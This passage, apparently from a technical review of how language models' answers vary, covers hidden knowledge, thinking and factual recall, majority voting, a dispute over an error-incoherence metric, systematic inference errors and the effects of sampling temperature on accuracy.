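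The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best external score across the three models, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. On 9%, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a probability below 0.3%, so sampling the same prompt more times is unlikely to help on these questions.

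The 9% figure is the most striking in the study, but it calls for some caution. The probe compared an answer from a database with wrong answers that the model had written, so it might have responded partly to where the answers came from. A fair control would be a wrong name of the same type that the model never generated, as in the re-elicitation test. The researchers also used only one wording per question, so another prompt might elicit some of the hidden answers. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of encoded facts whose recall depends on context. The two studies share several authors but used different models and questions, so neither settles the matter.

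The same experiment gives an unusually clean measure of what voting achieves on hard factual questions. These are the average accuracies of the three models, according to how the researchers picked the final answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Probe's favorite among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's favorite, with the right answer added to the list | 32.0% |
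| Perfect checker | 44.3% |

Voting over 1,000 samples scores almost nine points higher than a single random sample, but greedy decoding gets all but 0.8 points of that gain with one answer.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped models recall facts in WikiProfile, even though none of those facts takes several steps to work out. With thinking, GPT-5 recovered 64% of the encoded facts that it couldn't recall directly, and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 58%. Calderon and colleagues report a range of 40% to 65% across the models that their developers had trained to think. The rate was under 20% for facts that weren't encoded, but in the strongest models it is based on very few facts (about 17 for GPT-5).

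Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which closed most of the gap between the two. This fits the idea that a model can answer a reversed question by naming candidates and checking each one in the forward direction.

Models with built-in thinking became more consistently right when they used it, as well as more often right at least once. The researchers could therefore rule out more varied answers, which would turn up a right one more often, as the main cause of the improvement. The Gemma models, which think only when the prompt tells them to, were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer. Asking a small model to think step by step therefore seems to make its correct answers more intermittent.

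In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps models recall facts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from database entries. With thinking on, the models were more likely to produce a right answer at least once, however many answers the researchers sampled. For Qwen on SimpleQA Verified, this likelihood nearly doubled. Thinking helped no more on questions marked in SimpleQA Verified as needing several steps or some reasoning than on simple ones.

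Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the thinking contains. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one answer per question | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

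Each filler token adds another pass through the weights, which gives the model more computation before it answers. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the gain doesn't come only from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then did harm. In these figures, filler achieves about three quarters of the ordinary gain on one test and almost nine tenths on the other, although the last row comes from a separate calculation. Real thinking has a larger advantage over filler in coverage, which a vote doesn't use.

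The rest seems to come from facts that the model writes down while thinking. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such traces, deleted those that revealed the answer, and gave the list to the model with thinking off. It then answered Birendra, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. On both question sets, such lists recovered most of the coverage that thinking had added. The researchers call this factual priming. It resembles Calderon's storage test, except that the model writes its own context. However, the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the correct name could remain elsewhere in a list as a hint.

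When a model writes its own context, false facts in that context can also lead it to a wrong answer. The researchers checked every fact in the traces with a search-enabled model. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces without a false fact ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared the two kinds of trace within each question and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. However, some questions had as few as ten traces of a kind, and chance variation in small samples also pulls the slope below 1. False facts plausibly reduce accuracy, but the slope alone is weak evidence of how much.

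Keeping only traces whose facts were all verified would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking the facts requires a search engine, which could usually find the answer directly, so the researchers see more promise in rewarding such traces during training.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models with built-in thinking don't recall facts as well by default as they could. They tested four such models on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Telling the models to think step by step, which is unnecessary for mathematics or coding, improved their recall. Ma and Hewitt attribute this to training that rewards thinking mainly on mathematics, coding and tool use, and show that the same kind of reinforcement learning on factual questions also improves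 recall.

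## Reasoning slips and systematic reasoning errors

Reasoning slips vary from one attempt to the next, but errors caused by a faulty method recur. Knowledge errors can also vary, since a model that never learned a birthday gives a different date on each attempt. These patterns cast doubt on the common assumption among people who work with language models that knowledge errors recur and reasoning errors vary, so that voting should help with mathematics but not with trivia.

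Suppose someone drives to a town at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h. The average speed for the round trip is 48 km/h, because the driver spends more time at the slower speed. A model that slips in the arithmetic might answer 46, 52 or 84. Every time a model averages the two speeds, however, it gets 50.

### Voting over solutions

Xuezhi Wang and others introduced self-consistency in 2022. The model works through a problem step by step many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and a program returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues still describe this method as the dominant baseline for checking a model's reasoning in *How Language Models Fail* (2026). Ganesh and colleagues use "self-consistency" differently, to mean the chance that two prompts lead to the same answer.

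The method works well against slips. Suppose a problem takes twelve steps and the model has an 8% chance of a slip at each. Then 0.92¹², or 37%, of its solutions contain no slips. The other 63% are wrong, but they go wrong at different steps. Even if every slip at step five led to the same wrong number, only about 3% of solutions would contain that slip and no other. The right answer is therefore by far the most common, although most solutions are wrong.

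That calculation assumes that the model always picks the right method. If the model averages the two speeds in 60% of its solutions to the driving problem, the wrong answer, 50, wins any large vote over the correct answer, 48. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't apply directly to essays or to code that does the same thing in different ways.

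### Problems solved at least once

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, grows with the number of attempts. They generated up to 10,000 solutions per problem and used the number of correct ones to calculate how often a smaller batch would contain at least one. Test suites checked the programming solutions, and solutions to MATH competition problems counted as correct if the final answer matched.

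| Task | Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing real software) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% in 250 attempts |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma 2B | 0.02% | 7.1% in 10,000 |
| CodeContests | Eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% in 10,000 |
| MATH | Pythia 160M | 0.27% | 57% in 10,000 |

The last two rows suggest how much luck can contribute. Pythia 160M, a tiny model that almost never solves a competition problem, eventually produced the right final answer to more than half of them. Many such problems have short numerical answers, so a model can probably get the right number without a valid solution. A program that passes its tests is much harder to produce by accident, and no Pythia model produced one.

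Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the right answer at least once to 82.9% of 128 MATH problems in 100 attempts, and to all but two (98.4%) in 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy when choosing one answer by vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose by at most 0.9 points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick's log of a smaller model from the same family shows a similar gap.

Coverage often follows a simple formula as the number of attempts k grows:

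coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task, and a is negative. The curves rise slowly over several orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. For a single problem that a model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success instead climbs from low to high at around 1/p attempts and then flattens. The slow rise in the average therefore means that p varies widely across problems, with some at one in ten and others at one in ten thousand.

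There is therefore no natural line between problems a model can solve and problems it can't. The 44% of software issues that DeepSeek's model never repaired in 250 attempts could each have a success rate of up to about 1%. A problem unsolved after 10,000 attempts almost certainly has a rate below 0.03%, which is practically zero. Neither figure shows whether the attempts failed in the same way or in different ways.

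### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error varies between attempts. Their wider interest was whether advanced AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They borrowed a decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the prompt's worked examples and the random draws. Bias is then the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how far individual answers stray from the average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

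error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

A score of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a score of 1 means that no part of the error is.

They collected at least 30 answers per question from the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The benchmarks included GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs software over many steps. For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) passed in each of 30 runs.

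On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten sets of worked examples, with three answers sampled for each set. The reported variance therefore includes both prompt variance and sampling variance.

Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and the same happened on SWE-bench as the number of actions grew. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They split each question's samples at the median length, and the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

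The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on MMLU questions that needed little reasoning. On the hardest questions, they were at least as incoherent as the small ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. In a toy experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, and variance's share of the error grew with each step.

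Finally, they drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging must have this effect, so the result confirms that the measurements behave as expected but doesn't show how many more questions the averaged answers got right.

### What the variance share measures

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence gives misleading results. When they ran the original code on made-up sets of answers, a model that answered a question correctly eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scored 0.125.

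The cause is easiest to see when each answer is a single letter. Let g be the share of answers that are right and m the share that match the model's most common answer. In units of a constant that cancels out of the ratio, Graham and colleagues show that approximately

error = 1 − g, bias² = m − g, variance = 1 − m

If the most common answer is right, m equals g and the bias is zero, so the metric counts all the error on that question as variance.

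Given two questions with 30 answers each, a small model and a larger one might do equally well on the first, while only the larger one has learned to answer the second.

| | Right | Same wrong answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, question 1 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Small model, question 2 | 3 | 27 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Small model, both | 30 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
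| Larger model, question 1 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Larger model, question 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Larger model, both | 57 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The small model departs from its usual answer 6 times in 60 and the larger model 3 times, so the larger model is more consistent in the ordinary sense. But its error-incoherence is 1.00, compared with 0.20 for the small model, because it doesn't make the small model's consistent error on question 2.

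Hägele and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of bias and variance, but this doesn't remove the problem. Their Brier version uses squared differences between probabilities. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, its incoherence equals its share of right answers, so the small model scores 0.18 and the larger one 0.90. Similarly, the incoherence for each unit test on SWE-bench equals the test's pass rate. Any ratio of variance to error will tend to rise when a model stops making consistent errors, even if nothing else about it changes.

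Graham and colleagues calculated four other measures from the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample departs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the fifth of MMLU with the longest reasoning, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The same happened on GPQA.

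### Which findings survive

On hard questions, a larger share of larger models' remaining errors are departures from the model's usual answer, but the claim that larger models behave less consistently doesn't hold. The share of such errors may be more useful to someone who plans to take a vote, because voting removes them when the usual answer is right. But the ratio doesn't predict the gain from voting. In the two-question example, a vote over many answers from the small model would get question 1 right and question 2 wrong. That is no better than the average score of single answers, even though, by the ratio, 20% of the error is variance.

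This also looks like the reverse of what Tan and colleagues found on factual questions, where larger models' errors were more often the same in every sample. The difference partly supports the rule of thumb about knowledge and reasoning, but it could also come from the methods. Tan and colleagues used one prompt and short answers, while Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples and let the models reason before answering.

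The link with reasoning length holds up better. Graham and colleagues didn't re-test it, but the flaw they identified should work against it. The ratio tends to rise with accuracy, and accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so the flaw alone would have made the ratio fall. A more ordinary explanation is that models may be guessing on the hardest questions, since a model that picks evenly among three options scores 0.94 on the made-up data.

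The comparison within questions is the strongest evidence, because difficulty can't explain it. If the longer and shorter halves make about the same number of errors, a higher ratio means the longer solutions disagree more. This doesn't show that length causes the disagreement, because a model that runs into trouble early may write more as a result.

Graham and colleagues also argue that varied answers often come from unclear questions or from questions on which a model has no reason to prefer one answer. They therefore wrote questions with a single reading and either high stakes or a clear answer, and sampled each 20 times. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. In a smaller test, they asked 20 mostly factual questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, under three framings, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. When a model's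 answers varied appreciably, the variation between samples of one framing was several times the variation between framings. Most of that variation came from models that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow or harmful data, so the result may not apply to ordinary models.

### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Some reasoning errors should recur because the model settles on a wrong approach at the start and follows it to the end. Thoria and colleagues looked for signs of this in the probabilities a model assigns to each token as it reasons. They calculated five signals of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens, over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of a solution. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these signals whether the final answer would be wrong.

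They distinguish two patterns. In a committed failure, an early stretch of the solution predicts the error better than the whole solution does, and the researchers take the best stretch to mark the point where the model locked onto its path. In persistent uncertainty, prediction keeps improving until the end. They tested models from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics, science and programming. Of 23 combinations of model and test, they classified 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. (For one model, they counted the difficulty levels of a test separately.)

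The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Thoria and colleagues report that the early stretch did better than the whole solution in all 14 committed cases, with a very small p-value. But they had labelled a case committed only if the best of several early stretches beat the whole solution, so the result follows from the definition. The advantage in prediction is also small, averaging 0.013 in area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1. In one of the clearest cases, Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the first 256 tokens scored 0.43 and the whole solution 0.37.

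An early peak may mark where the hard part of the problem comes rather than where the model commits to a course. The classifier uses each signal's average as well as its maximum, and a long run of routine text after a difficult decision dilutes the averages.

More importantly for voting, the labels come from one solution per question, so they can't show whether an error repeats. Thoria and colleagues drew 15 solutions per question for only three models, all on GPQA. Agreement among the 15 predicted errors about equally well for all three models, scoring about 0.78, while the token signals from one solution scored about 0.42. Using both raised the score by 0.03 to 0.05. If committed failures reproduced the same wrong answer every time, agreement should have been useless for Gemma 4 31B, the one committed case.

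Gemma seems to have gained from the vote as well. It got 43 of 198 questions wrong with one solution each and 20 of 196 wrong with a vote over 15 solutions. If those counts are comparable, voting removed more than half the errors in a case labelled "committed". A model can commit early in each solution but to different paths in different solutions, which makes its errors intermittent.

The practical benefit of the token signals is that they save computation. The researchers could skip the vote on the 30% of questions where Gemma's single solution looked most confident without missing any questions that the vote got wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, they could skip only 20%.

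### Wrong inferences from known facts

Questions with a tempting wrong answer provide better evidence of systematic reasoning errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there.

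Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with two options and a stated condition that rules one out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 81, GPT-5.2 missed 44, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 18, and DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning, missed 182. A few questions are matters of judgment, such as whether to tap a busy lighting operator on the shoulder or send a message to the headset.

Different models made many of the same errors. At least one of the four models missed 211 questions, and DeepSeek missed 182 of these, leaving only 29 that it got right and another model missed. At least 52 of Claude's 81 errors were therefore on questions that DeepSeek also missed, compared with about 30 if the errors had been independent. Each question had two options, so when both models were wrong, they chose the same answer.

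Their larger test separates missing facts from bad inference. Each of its 2,925 questions gives a description that fits two similar scientists, plus one decisive fact that rules one of them out. The model gets only the candidates' names and has to pick one. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. A model that answers both of these questions correctly but picks the wrong scientist seems to have the knowledge and fail to use it.

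| Model | Thinking | Errors | Both facts known | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 699 | 424 | 275 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 182 | 66 | 116 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 1,089 | 600 | 489 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoning model | 309 | 140 | 169 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 344 | 198 | 146 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 300 | 159 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 73 | 57 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 92 | 74 | 18 |

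In 36% to 80% of their errors, models answered the separate questions about both facts correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Gemini's low error counts may not mean much, because it helped write the test.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a model of competing associations. If the training text links one candidate to a topic much more often than the other, the frequent link can win even when the prompt contradicts it. In simplified form, they prove that

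P(tempting answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (frequency of tempting link) / (frequency of right link)

The proof assumes much of what it is meant to explain, namely that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates. The researchers present this as a description of one kind of case, and they didn't measure any frequencies in training data. In their one indirect test, every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which goes against the simplest version of the idea. GPT-5.2 at high thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Perhaps models know more about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading links are specific ones, between a scientist and a particular award or institution.

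It is less certain whether the errors recur between samples, because the study doesn't report repeated answers from these models. The nearest evidence comes from tests of several error detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.53 on the scientist questions, close to chance, so the model's wrong answers were about as consistent as its right ones. Repeated errors could produce this score, but so could a small model giving inconsistent answers to every question.

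### Prompts that correct these errors

Putting the facts in the prompt worked best. When Hu and colleagues gave the models full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings in the table produced no errors. Claude at low thinking made 5 and DeepSeek without reasoning made 99. Adding profiles changes a prompt much more than paraphrasing it does, but in many cases the profiles gave the model information it could already state.

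Asking the model for the relevant facts first and then adding its answers to the question should therefore give part of the benefit without outside information. If Claude at low thinking always used the facts it gave correctly, 424 of its 699 errors would disappear. Hu and colleagues suggest related methods but haven't tested them, such as making the model identify the decisive condition before it answers, or comparing its final choice with facts it gives separately.

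More thinking greatly reduced errors in some models. Claude's errors fell by three quarters, and its errors on questions where it knew both facts fell from 424 to 66. DeepSeek's reasoning model made 72% fewer errors than its ordinary one. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini's small increase could be due to chance. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues found that larger thinking budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

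A solution that happens to run long is different from one written under a larger budget. Among solutions to the same question, the longer ones disagreed more but were not noticeably more accurate. Dropping the longest ones before a vote might therefore make the answers more consistent, but the data don't suggest it would raise accuracy much.

Thoria and colleagues did not test corrective prompts for failures that start with an early wrong choice. Their results for Gemma suggest that starting again is worth trying, because fresh solutions often reached a different answer. If new attempts keep using the same wrong method, as with the averaged speeds, the obvious next step is to prompt for a different one. For the driving problem, the prompt could ask for the total distance and total time first.

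None of these studies measured whether a plain rewording corrects a faulty method. The closest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, who found that the answers to about a third of competition math problems were right under some templates and wrong under others. Wording and layout can therefore change the outcome of a chain of reasoning, but the finding doesn't show whether they changed the method or only the slips.

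## Changing the sampling temperature

Unlike rewording or reformatting a question, changing the temperature leaves the prompt and the weights the same and affects only how randomly the output is sampled. People often lower the temperature hoping for more accurate answers, and raise it to get more varied answers before choosing one by vote.

### What the setting does

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token it could produce next. The program divides the scores by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

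P(token k) = e^(score k / T) / (sum of e^(score i / T) over all tokens i)

For three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Very high | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every token's score is divided by the same positive temperature, which keeps the scores in order, so the first token is the most likely at every temperature. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, a vote over enough samples will return the same answer at any temperature. But the first token's lead over the second shrinks from 75 percentage points at temperature 0.5 to 20 at temperature 2, so the vote needs many more samples to settle.

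When the model writes more than one token, the temperature can change which final answer is the most common. Suppose a model starts its solution to the average-speed problem in one of seven ways. One opening has a probability of 40% and leads to the wrong answer, 50. The other six have a probability of 10% each and lead to the right answer, 48. At temperature 1, 60% of the solutions are right. At 0.5, the model chooses the most likely opening 73% of the time, so the wrong answer becomes the most common. The two answers are equally common at about 0.77. If the most likely opening led to the right answer and the other six led to a wrong one, a low temperature would help.

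The same temperature can have different effects in different models. If training doubled all of a model's next-token scores, the new model at temperature 2 would behave exactly like the old one at temperature 1.

### Top-p and temperature zero

Many programs also use nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of p. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) describes such filters as being applied after the temperature. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.8 leaves two tokens at temperature 1 but only one at 0.5, so the choice is no longer random. Kim and colleagues found that their error labels were fairly stable across decoding settings, but they combined top-p with temperatures of 0.7 or less, so this result is little evidence about higher temperatures.

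At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. Companies run many users' requests together, and the rounding in the arithmetic can depend on which requests share the hardware. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) therefore treats a model as deterministic at zero only when there are no outside sources of randomness. These differences are too rare and haphazard to help with voting, so ten answers at temperature zero are about as useful as one.

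Some companies fix the temperature for their reasoning models, so users can only change the prompt or sample repeatedly. Where users can choose the temperature, the defaults have been somewhat arbitrary. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reports that OpenAI's default was 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4, and that the company gave no reason for either.

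### Accuracy of a single answer

Renze and Guven tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature did not significantly change any model's accuracy, or GPT-3.5's accuracy on a longer test of 1,000 questions. Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

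With 100 questions, averages can differ by several points through chance alone, so the short test could have missed modest effects. There is still good reason to expect stable averages, because the models got most questions either always right or always wrong, and gains and losses on the rest can cancel. On two of the ten subject tests, accuracy on individual problems changed significantly with temperature while the average stayed about the same. At temperature zero, repeated answers to the same problem were either all right or all wrong.

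Newer studies have more mixed results. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested recall of rare facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer gets full credit only if it gives both accounts and nothing false. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of full-credit answers by at most 0.46 percentage points in four open models, or about five of the 1,094 questions. This would be expected if the models lack the second account or can't recall it. The result doesn't show how often a model switched from one account to the other, since either one alone earns only partial credit.

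Temperature can greatly affect accuracy on ordinary factual questions. In the experiment on hidden knowledge by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, greedy answers were right about 1.6 times as often as random samples at temperature 1. The small models they tested spread much of their probability over many unlikely wrong answers, which greedy decoding never picks. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers, which may be why Renze and Guven saw so little change with temperature.

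The effect on longer tasks depends on the model and on whether it thinks before answering. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) tested six models at temperatures from 0 to 1 on writing code that simulates machines. The performance of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. Others got worse as the temperature rose when they answered without thinking, while gpt-oss-20b improved when it used thinking.

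Randomness can help a reasoning model break out of loops. Once a model starts repeating itself, the same continuation may be the most likely one every time, and greedy decoding will keep choosing it. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models whose weights have been compressed to about two bits each. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-32B solved 60.6% of its problems, and 28.8% of its answers got stuck in a loop. At temperature 0.6, it looped less often and solved 65.0%. Qwen3-8B, which compression had damaged more, solved 16% to 17% at either setting. Models that aren't compressed this heavily should loop less, so they probably gain less from sampling.

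Some reported effects are too small to mean anything. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at 32.1% at moderate temperatures, compared with 31.4% at temperature 0 and 29.5% at temperature 1. Each figure comes from 156 answers, so the percentages represent 50, 49 and 46 correct answers.

### Success rates on individual questions

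Orly and colleagues measured how the chance of a right answer to each question changes with temperature. They tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics and multiple-choice puzzles about what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, some as high as 4.2.

Nearly all the curves of success rate against temperature had one of two shapes. Either the model was always right at temperature zero and its success rate fell as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at zero and its success rate rose to a single peak and then fell. For many questions of the second type, the peak was very close to zero. These tended to be easy questions, on which a little randomness was enough to produce the right answer, often with a high success rate.

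A model can give the same wrong answer every time at temperature zero, yet a vote among samples at a slightly higher temperature might correct it. An error that repeats at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the weights encode a false fact.

### The best temperature for a vote

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test of temperature and voting. They had 13 open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answer 200 competition math problems from MATH 256 times each at every temperature, and took majority votes over 128 answers. They also had 13 models write short programs for the first 100 problems of MBPP, a programming test. They counted an MBPP problem as solved if at least one program passed the tests, so the tests acted as a perfect checker. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost, on average, compared with each model's best temperature.

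| Temperature | Vote on MATH | Checker on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Both columns show the same trade-off. At 0.1, the 128 answers are nearly identical, so the vote returns roughly what greedy decoding would. At 1.1, much of the added variety is new mistakes. Those mistakes do less harm with a checker than with a vote, and the best temperature with the checker was higher. The tasks differ too, so the checker doesn't account for the whole gap between the columns. On MATH, the difference between 0.5 and 0.7 is less than one problem per model.

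The best temperature also rises with the number of votes, at least up to about 32. At a high temperature, a few votes are too noisy to identify the most common answer, but many votes can identify it even when its lead is small. With a single answer, no vote filters out mistakes, so a low temperature is safer.

Models tuned for mathematics could use higher temperatures than general models. General models did best at about 0.3 to 0.7, while a Mistral model tuned on the task stayed within two points of its best accuracy from 0.5 to 1.5. Du and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for specialized ones. Specialized models probably score the right steps further above the alternatives, so it takes a higher temperature to produce the same variety.

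Accuracy falls quickly above the best temperature range. Du and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which 10 suitable tokens score about 0 and 30,000 unsuitable ones score −10. Each unsuitable token is very unlikely, but there are many of them. If the suitable tokens all score exactly 0, the chance of drawing an unsuitable one is 0.2% at temperature 0.7, 12% at 1 and 42% at 1.2. An unsuitable token also makes later ones more likely, because the model continues from its own text.

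As the temperature rises, the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly jumps. Most of this jump disappeared when the model had to follow its own greedy answer, with the uncertainty still computed at the same high temperatures. So the jump comes mainly from the bad text the model has already produced, and only partly from the flatter probabilities.

Unsuitable tokens can't explain all of the damage, though. On MATH, the researchers let the models draw only from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which would exclude almost all of the 30,000, and votes still got worse at temperatures of 0.9 and above. Plausible but wrong choices among those 20 tokens probably cause much of the loss.

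Du and colleagues use the jump in uncertainty to choose a temperature without needing any right answers. Their method lost 0.3 points on MATH, compared with 0.8 for the best single temperature. That difference is one problem in 200, so someone without time to tune could use 0.6 or 0.7 for a general model and lose little. The models were small and had no built-in thinking, and the researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so the best range for a current reasoning model could be different.

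### Mixing temperatures

If questions differ in their best temperature, it might help to spread the attempts over several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tried this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and the same puzzles about beliefs. They drew 1,024 answers at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature for the model they plotted, but pooling the answers from all the temperatures increased coverage by an average of 7.3 points compared with 1,024 answers at 0.6.

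The pool contains about twelve times as many answers, which would raise coverage even at the same temperature. Wu and colleagues checked this for one model on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. After they excluded right answers that came from invalid reasoning, drawing 13,312 answers at a single temperature solved no more problems than drawing 1,024. Mixing temperatures solved two more.

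They conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures, but their example doesn't establish this. The problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. The model was right in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have a 14% chance of getting none right at 0.9. The smooth curves that Orly and colleagues measured also suggest that success rates change gradually with temperature.

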